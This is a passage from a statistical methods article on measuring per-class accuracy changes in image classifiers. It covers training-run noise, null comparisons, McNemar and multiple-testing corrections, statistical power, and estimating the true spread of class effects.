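When several runs are available, an analyst should estimate $\sigma_{\text{image}}$ from all of them rather than apply the flip formula to a single pair of networks. For each image, the analyst computes the share of runs that classify it correctly under the new recipe minus the share under the old one. The standard deviation of these differences, divided by $\sqrt{n}$, covers the image noise and most of the remaining run noise. It misses only run effects that move the whole class together. With the single-pair formula, some of the flips are accidents of training, so an analyst who then adds run noise counts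 them twice.

### How much training runs differ

Several parts of training are random, including the starting weights, the order of the images and the crops. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range from 89.01% to 90.83%. With longer training and 500 seeds, the standard deviation was 0.20 points. For ImageNet, Picard finetuned three pretrained networks with 50 seeds each. The standard deviations were about 0.1 points, and the gaps between the best and worst runs were 0.4 to 0.5 points.

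Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested this by splitting the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves and training 60,000 networks. If some seeds were better, the networks that did well on one half would also do well on the other. After full-length training, the top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

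Jordan found that a network's errors on different test images are nearly independent. For one pair of images, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% classified the second correctly. If the two results were unrelated, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. If every image had its own fixed chance of being classified correctly, independent of the others, overall accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The observed value is 0.149. Jordan estimates that the networks' true accuracy, on an unlimited supply of similar images, varies by only 0.033 points. Most of the difference between runs therefore comes from the limited number of test images.

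This makes run noise much larger for a class than for the whole test set. With $K$ classes of equal size that vary independently, the standard deviation for a typical class is $\sqrt{K}$ times the overall one. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and found an overall standard deviation of 0.118 points. With 1,000 classes, that implies a standard deviation of about 3.7 points for the accuracy on a class of 50 images, and about 5.3 points for the difference in that accuracy between two separately trained networks. Run noise that looks negligible in average accuracy can therefore produce many of the differences seen between classes.

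Direct measurements are of the same order. In *Fair Comparison*, Gwilliam, Teuscher and colleagues (2021) finetuned ten networks from the same pretrained weights on each of several datasets with closely related classes. The standard deviation of each class's accuracy between runs averaged 4.0 points for 200 bird species and 2.6 points for 196 car models. In a larger set of 555 North American bird classes, accuracy on some classes differed by 35 points between two of the ten networks. Birds with few training images tended to have less consistent accuracy between runs.

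Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, likewise found that class accuracy varied much more than overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They interpret the extra variation in small groups as training noise amplifying bias. Part of that extra variation arises simply because accuracy varies more when it is measured on fewer test images.

Jordan's result does not rule out real differences in class accuracy between runs. One network may predict "cat" more often and another "dog", so that each gains on one class what it loses on the other and overall accuracy stays the same. Jordan also checked pairs of images and found only five in the CIFAR-10 test set that departed from independence by 2 percentage points or more, but this check is far too coarse to detect such differences. The variance of a class's true accuracy between runs equals the average covariance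 between the errors on its images, so a standard deviation of 1 point requires an average covariance of only 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points.

Distribution shift is a clearer exception. For the 1,000 ImageNet networks, Jordan estimates that true accuracy varies between runs by 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images, 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, 0.179 on ObjectNet, 0.181 on ImageNet-R and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch. Among 50 networks, the best and worst will typically differ by more than a point in true accuracy on sketches. Researchers use these shifted test sets to evaluate robustness interventions, so a single run is less reliable for judging an intervention than for measuring accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images.

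Seeds can affect other measures far more than they affect ordinary accuracy. Certified robustness is the share of test images for which a program can prove that no pixel change below a given size alters the network's answer. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached 99.4%. Certified robustness averaged 54.3% at one size of pixel change, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

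Each of these figures rests on only 100 images, but the choice of images does not explain the spread. Networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.966, so some seeds did produce better networks than others. On photographs of possible frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, and Le and Cao conclude that seeds that do well on one set of images often do not do well on another. The evidence for this is weak, because with ten networks an observed correlation of 0.31 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8.

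### Choosing the runs

Using the same seed for both recipes does little to cancel run noise when training starts from scratch. Jordan trained pairs of networks with identical seeds, except that one network had a single starting weight multiplied by 1.001. After long training, the two disagreed on 5.14% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Any real intervention disturbs training more than that change to one weight. Even the same recipe with the same seed can produce different networks, because graphics processors add numbers in varying order and round differently each time. Zhuang and colleagues fixed every seed for one CIFAR-10 network and still found a standard deviation of 0.13 points, compared with 0.17 when the seeds varied too. Finetuning both versions from the same pretrained weights pairs them better, because it removes the differences that arose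 in pretraining.

Three runs per method are common but give little evidence about which method is better. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares variants of an image recognition method on ImageNet-R with three seeds each. One variant beat another by 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to +0.82. The interval is wide partly because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread between runs, which raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from the usual 1.96 to 4.30. Ten runs with the same spread would have narrowed the interval to about ±0.21 points around the estimate. The noise is many times larger at class level. Five to ten runs per recipe is a reasonable minimum for a claim about a method.

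Chefer and colleagues finetuned each of their seven models three times, changing both the seed and the 500 training classes between runs. They reported the three runs only as means and standard deviations for whole test sets, so we cannot tell from their class charts whether breastplate loses accuracy every time. Even with class results for each run, a class that lost accuracy in one run and not in another would be hard to interpret, because it might have been used for finetuning in only one of them. Keeping the 500 classes fixed in some runs and redrawing them in others would separate the effect of the seed from that of the choice of classes.

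The published standard deviations suggest that these runs differed by more than independent errors on individual images. On ImageNet-A, they range from 0.2 to 0.8 points, with 0.7 for ViT-B. Independent errors would give only 0.58 points, even if every one of the 7,500 images had a 50% chance of being classified correctly. The estimate is rough because it comes from three runs, but it fits Jordan's finding that networks really do differ on shifted images. Anyone with the 21 finetuned models could easily check whether the loss on breastplate repeats across runs by counting how many of them lost accuracy on that class, although all 21 would be tested on the same 11 photographs.

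### The null comparison

Repeated runs show how much the change in a class's results varies, but not how much of that change comes from the component being tested. Finetuning a network changes some of its predictions whatever the loss, and so does another round of training after pruning. A null comparison measures these changes by repeating the whole procedure without that component.

The active ingredient in the relevance-map method is the relevance loss, which has a background part and a foreground part. A null comparison for ViT-B would go as follows.

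1. Start from the same pretrained weights and use the same 1,500 images, 50 passes, batch size and learning rate. Set the weight of the relevance loss to zero and leave the confidence loss at 0.2. Do not choose a new learning rate, because that would change a second thing.
2. Finetune ten networks in this way and ten with the full loss, using matching sets of images and seeds.
3. Run the original network and all twenty finetuned ones on the same test images, with the same code and the same set of allowed answers.
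4. Calculate every class change from the original network, separately for each run.
5. Compare the class changes of the null runs with those of the full runs. Useful figures are the standard deviation across classes, the number of classes that move by more than 10 points, and the averages of the 50 largest gains and losses.

Suppose the 50 largest gains average 9 points with the full loss and 7 points in the null runs. Most of the gain shown in the chart would then be unrelated to the relevance loss. The estimated effect of the relevance loss on a single class is the average change in the full runs minus the average change in the null runs.

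Chefer and colleagues did not publish this comparison. Each time they removed one part of the loss, they kept the background part or the foreground part. Without the background part, ViT-B still gained 3.1 points on ImageNet-A and 4.6 on ObjectNet. The foreground part may have caused these gains, or finetuning with the confidence loss alone may have produced some of them. Running the comparison would take little compute, since the team finetuned its small and base-sized models on a single consumer graphics card.

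A null run can also change the network too little. When the network is already almost certain about an image, the confidence loss barely changes the network, so finetuning with that loss alone might flip only 2% of the test images. For a class of 50 images, this gives a standard deviation of 2 points, compared with 4.5 points at a 10% flip rate. A full method with the higher flip rate would then show a wider spread than the null even if its flips were scattered at random. Analysts should therefore report both flip rates. If the rates differ greatly, a second null can keep the relevance loss but shuffle the masks between images, so that the loss still changes the network but no longer directs it to the object. Shuffled masks will probably lower average accuracy, so analysts need to subtract the overall change before comparing spreads.

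Interventions that require training from scratch, such as random crops or adversarial training, need a different null, made by training several networks with the ordinary recipe and comparing them with one another. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) compares five runs with random crops and five without in all 25 pairings, and comparing the five plain runs with one another could provide a null. Pairs that share a network are not independent evidence, so *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of how finetuned classifiers come to misclassify images they once got right, calculated its intervals by resampling its ten runs instead of the 45 pairs they formed.

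### Saving predictions and adjusting for the average

Every run should save a file with one line per test image, giving the image's name, true class, predicted class and the model's confidence. These files are enough to calculate both the class accuracies and the flips between two runs. Class accuracies alone don't show the flips, because a class that stays at 80% may have had none or ten in each direction.

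Per-image results from different runs must be matched by image name. The first version of *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* matched them by position in the file, although the runs had divided the images differently. The correlations between runs were 0.002 to 0.137, and the paper reported that forgetting of individual images was not reproducible. Matching the same runs by file path gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.53.

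The test images also have to stay the same. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) measures churn, the share of examples on which two trained models disagree, for three divisions of the data into training and test examples. Churn depended on the division, so the paper compares methods only within a single division.

The analyst must also choose how to allow for the change in overall accuracy. ViT-B gained 8.1 points on ImageNet-A, so a class that gained 3 points did worse than average without being harmed. Subtracting the overall change gives that class −5.1. Using a ratio can give a different result. Overall accuracy rose from 16.0% to 24.1%, a factor of 1.5, so a class that went from 4% to 8% gained less than average in points but more by ratio. Subtraction is easier to interpret and works for classes that start at zero. Ratios suit cases in which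 many classes start too low to lose 8 points. On test sets where most classes are above 90%, the ratio of error rates is more informative than the ratio of accuracies. The analyst should choose one method before looking at the classes and report the raw change beside the result, because people who use the classifier care whether it got worse at their class, regardless of how the others changed.

### Choosing classes on one half and measuring them on the other

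Jordan's split of the test images also works for classes. We can divide each class's images at random into two halves, choose the most harmed classes on one half, and measure their loss on the other. This avoids the exaggeration that comes from ranking classes and measuring their loss on the same images.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 classes of 50 images, 10% of the images flip, and real effects vary across classes with a standard deviation of 3 points. The 50 classes most harmed on their first 25 images will lose about 14 points on average on those images, but only 2.6 on the other 25. The 2.6 is an unbiased estimate of the average effect on those 50 classes. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the images.

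The two halves have to be independent. In ImageNet-Sketch, a drawing and its mirrored copy belong in the same half. If both halves use the same pair of networks, a peculiarity of one training run can appear in both, so a claim about the training recipe is safer if the researchers choose classes with one set of runs and measure them with another. ImageNet-V2 has too few images per class to split, so it serves better as the second half for classes chosen on ImageNet.

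Some classes matter enough to justify collecting new photographs. If 10% of images flip, reducing the standard deviation of a class change to 2 points takes 250 images per class, which is feasible for three or four classes but impractical for a thousand. Whoever collects the images should follow the original procedure and finish selecting them before seeing how either model labels them. The final estimate should use only the new images, since the old ones were used to choose the class.

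A reader can often tell from a finished report which of these steps its authors left out.

| Omitted step | How it appears in the report |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs | The class changes come from one network, but the text attributes them to the method |
| Allowance for image noise | The error bars come only from different seeds and look too narrow for classes with ten images |
| Null comparison | The text credits the new loss with every gain and loss that followed finetuning |
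| Predictions per image | Each class has an accuracy before and after, but no count of flips in each direction |
| Allowance for the overall change | Nearly all classes move the same way, and the text explains them one by one |
| Separate images for choosing and measuring | The most quoted losses are the largest in the chart, and shrink in later work |
| More images for important classes | A long discussion of one class rests on about a dozen photographs |

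## Testing changes in many classes at once

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the intervention made no difference to a class's accuracy. The p-value is the probability, if that hypothesis is true, of a change at least as extreme as the one observed. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. For one class and two fixed networks, the test only requires counting the images that flip between right and wrong. Testing every class of ImageNet is harder, because a thousand tests produce many false alarms and most classes have so few images that the test can detect only large changes.

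### The exact McNemar test

Suppose the 100 snowplow photographs from the opening example, on which accuracy fell from 85% to 73%, divide as follows.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Wrong before | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

There are 18 flips, 15 losses and 3 gains. If the intervention made no difference to snowplows, each flip was as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that 18 tosses split at least as unevenly as 15 to 3. For $g$ gains and $l$ losses it is

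$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(g,l)}\binom{g+l}{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,g+l}},$$

or 1 if $g=l$. Here it comes to 2 × 988 / 262,144, or 0.0075. This is the exact version of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947.

The same 12-point loss would give a p-value of 0.065 if it came from 24 losses and 12 gains, so the two class accuracies alone are not enough to calculate the p-value. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* could not use McNemar's test to compare two methods on photographs of 200 bird species. Both methods had used the same test images, but the earlier code had saved only overall scores.

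When all $m$ flips go the same way, the formula reduces to $p=2^{1-m}$.

| Flips, all in one direction | p-value | Change with 10 images | Change with 50 images | Change with 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 20 points | 4 points | 0.2 points |
| 5 | 0.063 | 50 points | 10 points | 0.5 points |
| 6 | 0.031 | 60 points | 12 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 100 points | 20 points | 1 point |
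| 16 | 0.00003 | impossible | 32 points | 1.6 points |

In a class with ten images, accuracy must fall by at least 60 percentage points for the drop to be significant at the 0.05 level. ViT-B classified two breastplate images correctly before finetuning but not after, which gives a p-value of 0.5, the probability that two fair coin flips match.

McNemar's test is much stricter than the funnel limits. At a 10% flip rate, the accuracy of a ten-image class changes by 30 points or more in only 1.6% of cases, yet three flips in one direction give a McNemar p-value of 0.25. The funnel calculation assumes that the class has the same flip rate as the rest of the test set, so three flips in ten images are unusual in themselves. McNemar's test takes the number of flips as given and uses only their direction. It therefore ignores some evidence, but it avoids false alarms about difficult classes, in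 which many images flip both ways.

The exact test is also more cautious than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-alarm rate at the 0.05 threshold for 9,595 combinations of sample size and success rate. With 10 to 30 pairs, the rate averaged 0.9% instead of 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-alarm rate did not exceed 5% in any of the combinations. In one of their examples, seven of 21 children developed overreactive airways after a stem cell transplant and one child recovered from them, which gives an exact p-value of 0.070 and a mid-p value of 0.039. When all flips go in one direction, the mid-p value is half the exact one, so five flips are enough to pass at 0.05. However, Fagerland and colleagues did not examine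 the much lower thresholds needed for testing hundreds of classes, where the exact test is the safer choice.

### A thousand tests

If an intervention affects no class and each of 1,000 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 classes will appear to have changed. The exact McNemar test is conservative, so it produces fewer false alarms. With 50 images per class, 10% of which flip between correct and incorrect, it would flag about 9 unaffected classes, and the mid-p version would flag about 25. Tests on averages over many training runs would flag close to 50.

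The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 classes, the p-value has to be 0.00005 or less, which keeps the chance of one or more false alarms below 5%. Fifteen flips, all in one direction, give a p-value of 0.00006, so a class needs at least 16. On the ImageNet validation set, 16 flips in one direction change a class's accuracy by 32 percentage points. No class can reach 16 flips on ImageNet-V2, which has only ten images per class.

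Such a strict threshold misses most real effects. In a simulation in *Comparing samples* (2014), a test that detected 80% of real effects when run alone detected about 33% after a Bonferroni correction for 10 tests, 8% for 100 and 0.2% for 10,000. Holm's method is slightly more lenient. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

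These corrections reduce statistical power only slightly when the tests are few and the samples large. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) tests a way to keep image classifiers from being misled by words written in a picture. It compares accuracy on the same images before and after the intervention, using five models and four sets of such pictures, which gives 20 comparisons. After Holm's correction, 19 of the 20 gains remained significant. The exception came from a set with only 110 images.

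Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that avoiding every false alarm is often unnecessary. For example, someone screening chemicals for possible drugs can tolerate a few false leads as long as most leads are good. Benjamini and Hochberg therefore proposed limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. Their procedure has four steps.

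1. Choose the share of false alarms to tolerate, $q$, for example 0.05.
2. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the $i$-th p-value with $iq/m$, and find the largest $i$ for which the p-value is no greater than this.
4. Declare that class and all classes above it in the list changed.

Suppose an analyst tests ten classes of 100 images each, with these invented results.

| Rank | Class | Losses | Gains | Change | p-value | Threshold $iq/m$ |
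|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lemon | 1 | 13 | +12 | 0.0018 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Snowplow | 15 | 3 | −12 | 0.0075 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Canoe | 7 | 0 | −7 | 0.0156 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Golf ball | 4 | 15 | +11 | 0.0192 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Tractor | 8 | 1 | −7 | 0.0391 | 0.025 |
| 6–10 | Five others | | | | above 0.3 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

Without a correction, five classes are significant. Only lemon meets the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selects the four classes with the smallest p-values. Canoe is included even though it misses the threshold for its own rank, because golf ball, ranked fourth, meets its threshold.

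The 5% limit holds on average over many studies, so a particular list may contain a larger share of false alarms or none. The proof also assumes that the tests are independent. This is reasonable when comparing two fixed networks, since each class has its own photographs. It is less safe when comparing averages over training runs, because one class may gain what another loses. A stricter version of the procedure allows for any dependence between tests, but its thresholds are about 7.5 times lower for 1,000 classes.

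Even this procedure detects few changes in small classes. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, ten flips, all in one direction, count as a detected change only if at least 40 classes have evidence that strong. ImageNet-V2 has ten photographs per class, so all ten would have to flip the same way in at least 40 classes.

### Thirty networks for each level of pruning

Averaging over many training runs makes tests of individual classes far more sensitive. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 uncompressed ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and 30 more for each level of pruning, all from new random starting weights. Pruning gradually removed the smallest weights during training, up to 30, 50, 70 or 90% of all weights. They also tried three forms of quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits after training.

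For each network, they subtracted overall accuracy from class accuracy, which gives each class 30 values with pruning and 30 without. They compared the two averages with Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads:

$$t=\frac{\bar d_{\text{pruned}}-\bar d_{\text{ordinary}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{pruned}}^2/30+s_{\text{ordinary}}^2/30}} .$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average of the 30 values and $s$ is their standard deviation. A class is significant at 0.05 if $t$ is above about 2 or below about −2. Jordan's ImageNet networks imply a run-to-run standard deviation of 3.7 points, which makes the denominator of $t$ about 1 point. A class then has to move only about 2 points relative to the average, compared with at least 12 points when there is only a single pair of networks.

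Hooker and colleagues did not correct for the number of classes, so about 50 of the 1,000 would be significant by chance. The last column of the table shows 50 divided by the number of classes found significant. Benjamini and Hochberg give this ratio as an upper estimate of the share of false alarms.

| Setting | Overall accuracy | Significant classes | False alarms, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
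| No compression | 76.68% | | |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 74% |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 29% |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 13% |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 8% |
| 16-bit weights (float16) | 76.65% | 58 | 86% |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 35% |
| 8-bit weights, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 42% |

The counts for 70% and 90% pruning are far beyond chance, and most of the classes counted have probably changed on these test images. Some classes also changed where the counts were 119, 144 and 170, but many of the classes counted there would be false alarms. The 68 classes at 30% pruning are weak evidence of change. If the tests were independent, the chance count would vary by about 7 either side of 50, and dependence between classes could make it vary more. Chance alone could explain the 58 classes for float16 and the results for CIFAR-10, where one, one, none and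 two of the ten classes were significant at the four levels of pruning.

For float16, 50 false alarms is the right number to expect only if the quantised networks were trained separately from the ordinary ones. Hooker and colleagues write that they trained a separate population for each compression method, but also that they applied quantisation after training, so the float16 networks could be converted copies of the 30 ordinary ones. Welch's test assumes that the two groups are independent. If they were copies, it would greatly overstate the noise, because each copy would share the peculiarities of its original. With a correlation of 0.5 between originals and copies, 1,000 unaffected classes would give about 5 false alarms, and with 0.9 practically none. In that case, 58 would be strong evidence of an effect, and the right test would have been a paired t-test on the 30 differences.

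Another reported result suggests that the float16 networks were trained separately from the ordinary networks rather than converted from them. The two groups' most common answers differed on 2,019 test images, about 4% of the test set. Converted copies would be unlikely to disagree that often, since rounding to 16 bits rarely changes a prediction and overall accuracy differed by only 0.03 points, but separately trained groups could. If so, float16 is a null comparison, and its 58 significant classes show roughly how many chance produces in this design.

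Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation harms classes less unevenly than pruning, but their counts of significant classes do not show this for the same loss of overall accuracy. They compare 119 classes for fixed-point weights with 637 at 90% pruning, but the pruned networks had lost 4 points of overall accuracy and the quantised ones only 0.2. At 30% pruning, overall accuracy was the same as with fixed-point weights, 76.46%, and only 68 classes were significant.

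The test subtracts overall accuracy from each class's accuracy, so a class that kept its accuracy at 90% pruning counts as having gained 4.1 points. Hooker and colleagues define "no effect" as an unchanged ratio of class accuracy to overall accuracy, but their test uses the difference. At 90% pruning, a class that starts at 40% accuracy would have to lose 2.1 points to keep the ratio unchanged, but 4.1 points to keep the difference unchanged.

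All the networks were tested on the same 50 images per class, so the tests support claims about pruning's effect on those images, not on new ones. Even a large count of significant classes could depend on which images were chosen. Suppose pruning makes some images harder and others easier regardless of class, and the change in the chance of a correct answer has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across images. By luck, some classes will contain more of the images that become harder. With thirty networks per group, the tests are precise enough that about 400 of the 1,000 classes would show significant effects, although no class would lose more than another on a large new set of images.

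To support a claim about new images, a test must treat the images as the sample and use the difference between the two groups' accuracy on each image. If these differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, their mean over 50 images has a standard error of 2.1 points. This is twice the standard error in the Welch test, but less than half the 4.5 points for a single pair of networks when 10% of images flip between correct and incorrect.

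### Testing all classes together or in groups

When classes are too small to test one by one, an analyst can still test whether any of them changed. If the classes are of equal size, the test statistic can be the sum over classes of the squared net flips, $(g-l)^2$. To estimate what sums chance alone would produce, the analyst keeps the flips in each class, assigns each flip's direction by a simulated coin toss, recalculates the sum, and repeats this several thousand times.

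With 1,000 classes of 50 images each and 10% of images flipping, the coin-toss sums average 5,000 and exceed about 5,360 only 5% of the time. If real effects vary across classes with a standard deviation of 3 points, the observed sum will be around 7,200. The overall test would almost certainly detect effects of this size, while the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would usually select no class. Even on ImageNet-V2, the overall test would detect them somewhat more than half the time.

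When overall accuracy has changed, the program should test whether classes differ from one another by shuffling the labels "gain" and "loss" among all flipped images, then measuring how far the number of gains in each class departs from what the overall share of gains predicts. If it assigned the labels with a fair coin, the test would also detect a gain shared by every class. Even with shuffling, classes in hard test sets such as ImageNet-A may differ simply because of their starting accuracies, since a class that starts at 0% can only gain.

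Testing groups of classes gives more specific answers. A group of a hundred dog breeds with 50 test images each has 5,000 images, and if 10% of them flip, the standard deviation of the group's average change is 0.45 points. A change of 1 point would be significant, although in a single breed it would amount to half an image. The analyst can apply McNemar's test to all the group's flips, but gains in some breeds may cancel losses in others.

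The analyst has to choose the groups before seeing the class changes, unlike the fruit classes in *CropCop*, which were not chosen this way. For an intervention against reliance on backgrounds, someone who has not seen the results could rate how easily each class can be guessed from its usual background. The analyst could then compare the changes in the highest-rated and lowest-rated classes.

Two studies illustrate planned comparisons. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) measured how accurately people classified nine types of image. It first tested whether accuracy differed among the types, then made eight planned comparisons with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. *CÆNL* (2026), a study of how to choose which images to label for training, specified seven comparisons of accuracy on ordinary images and seven on adversarially altered images, with Holm's correction within each set. It also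 reports that the researchers planned some later comparisons after seeing earlier results. Readers need to know this because earlier results can influence which comparisons look worth making.

### Rules for calling a class damaged

Statistical significance alone is a poor way to define damage to a class, because it depends on the number of test images as well as the size of the loss. A loss of 1 percentage point in accuracy can be significant with thousands of images, while a loss of 50 points is not significant with ten. Some researchers instead count a class as damaged only if its accuracy falls by at least a set amount repeatedly across training runs.

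Biswas (2026) used such a rule in *Input-Layer Starvation* for small networks that sort internet traffic, rather than images, into 34 types, 33 of them attacks. In each of five runs, Biswas pruned a separately trained network and compared it with its unpruned version. A class counts as damaged in a run if its accuracy falls by at least 10 points and by more than twice the standard deviation of its accuracy across unpruned networks. It counts as damaged by the pruning method if this happens in at least three of the five runs.

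Removing 80% of the weights from every layer lowered overall accuracy from 70.8% to 55.2% and damaged 17 of the 34 classes. When Biswas left the 192 weights of the first layer alone and pruned the rest as before, pruning damaged only 2 classes. These counts use a minimum loss for damage of 10 points, but the difference between the methods remains at other thresholds. The first method damaged 22 classes at 5 points and 14 at 15 points, while the second damaged 2 and 1. Any study that uses a damage threshold should report results at several thresholds.

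Biswas relies on the size of the losses across runs instead of significance tests, which would have been weak with so few runs. If a class loses accuracy in all five runs, a test that uses only the direction of the change gives a p-value of 0.063, the same as the chance that five coin flips all land the same way. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* points out that with three runs, the Wilcoxon test, a common rank-based test, cannot give a p-value below 0.25 however large the effect.

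The rule suits the traffic data because the test set averages about 16,000 records per class (549,271 in total). It needs adjusting for small image classes. With 50 images per class and 10% of them flipping between right and wrong, about 22 of 1,000 unaffected classes lose 10 points or more by chance in any one run. If the flips were unrelated between runs, hardly any of these classes would lose that much in three runs out of five. But every run uses the same photographs, and if the same images flip each time, all 22 could meet the three-run requirement. ImageNet-V2 has only 10 images per class, so one additional error is a 10-point loss. At the same flip rate, about 275 of 1,000 unaffected classes would lose at least 10 points in one run.

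An image study could set a minimum drop in accuracy that would matter in use, require a class to show it in most of five to ten runs, and confirm it on photographs that weren't used to choose the class. The analyst should also apply the whole rule to null runs. If the rule identifies 15 damaged classes in the null runs and 20 with the intervention, the 20 are weak evidence that the intervention caused damage.

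### What a non-significant result leaves open

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. It depends on the number of images and on how many of them flip between right and wrong. A true loss of 10 points could mean that 10% of images flip from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, or that 15% flip from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The table gives the power of the exact McNemar test in both cases.

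| Images in the class | 10% lost, none gained | 15% lost, 5% gained | 15% lost, 5% gained, Bonferroni for 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 50 | 38% | 24% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

On the ImageNet validation set, the test would therefore miss 60% to 80% of the classes that really lost 10 points, even without a correction for multiple testing. In a class with ten images, it would almost never detect the loss. A class needs about 165 images to reach 80% power in the second case. Finding no significant losses on ImageNet-V2, which has ten images per class, is therefore almost no evidence about whether the intervention harmed individual classes.

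A confidence interval shows how large a drop in accuracy is still possible when a test finds no significant change. Suppose a class of 50 images has five losses and two gains. The p-value is 0.45, but the 95% interval for the change runs from about −16 to +4 points, so the drop could be large. To call a class unharmed, the analyst should first decide how large a drop would be tolerable, then show that the interval excludes anything worse. If the intervention has no real effect and 10% of images flip, the analyst needs about 315 images for an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of more than 5 points.

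Low power also distorts significant results, because a weak test detects a real effect mainly when chance has exaggerated it (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*). In the example with 50 images, 15% losses and 5% gains, the true loss is 10 points, but the significant losses average about 18 points. In a ten-image class, an apparent loss must be at least 60 points to reach significance.

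Card and colleagues found that even whole test sets in language research were often too small. One standard set, with 1,725 sentence pairs, could reliably detect only improvements of about 1.6 points or more, while papers claiming a new record on it reported an average improvement of 0.6 points. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of past comparisons had adequate power. The problem is worse for class-level claims, because most ImageNet test sets have at most a tenth as many images per class as that set has sentence pairs.

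Power should be calculated before the experiment. Card and colleagues advise against calculating it afterwards from the observed effect, which may be exaggerated. They recommend simulation, which means assuming a rate of gains and losses, generating many artificial test sets, and counting how often the test detects the difference. The free program G*Power does the calculation for McNemar's test, and *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* describes the settings, including the flip rate and the odds ratio.

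A report can also state how small an effect its tests could detect. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether language-model agents respect limits on what they may do, has 45 paired scenarios per comparison. For each possible number of flips, it lists the smallest significant imbalance and the difference that the test would detect 80% of the time. It also marks results that are significant but smaller than that difference. A class-level study could similarly list, for each class size, the smallest loss it could reliably detect.

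## Estimating the real spread of class effects

A list of significant classes gives little idea of whether the true effect in a typical class differs from the average by 1 point or by 10. A bar chart of class changes exaggerates the spread because every bar includes noise. An analyst can estimate how much the noise adds to the spread and subtract it, then, with more assumptions, adjust the estimate for each class.

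### Why the observed spread is too large

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied models whose accuracy differs between groups of people, such as age groups or speakers of different languages. Their algebra also holds for image classes. Let $y_c$ be the measured change in class $c$, $\delta_c$ its true change on an unlimited supply of similar images, and $\sigma_c^2$ the variance of the noise in $y_c$. With $K$ classes, the observed variance of the $y_c$ is the sum of their squared distances from their mean, divided by $K-1$. Its expected value follows in four steps.

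1. The sum of squared distances, $\sum_c (y_c-\bar y)^2$, equals $\sum_c y_c^2-K\bar y^2$.
2. Noise raises the expected value of each $y_c^2$ from $\delta_c^2$ to $\delta_c^2+\sigma_c^2$, so the first term grows by $\sum_c\sigma_c^2$.
3. Noise also moves the mean. If the errors in different classes are independent, $K\bar y^2$ grows by $\frac{1}{K}\sum_c\sigma_c^2$.
4. The sum of squared distances therefore grows by $\frac{K-1}{K}\sum_c\sigma_c^2$. Dividing by $K-1$ gives

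$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{observed}}]=V_{\text{true}}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_c\sigma_c^2 .$$

On average, the observed variance of the class effects is their true variance plus the average noise variance. Upward and downward errors both add to it on average, because variance is computed from squared deviations.

Noise inflates other summaries too. Lum and colleagues prove that the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the mean, comes out too high because the average size of a noisy deviation exceeds the size of the average deviation. A similar argument applies to the largest distance from the mean. They also simulated both summaries, along with the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest values, and the generalised entropy index, which economists use to measure income inequality. They split 5,000 simulated people evenly into groups, varying the number of groups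 from 5 to 150, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. Every summary was too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups.

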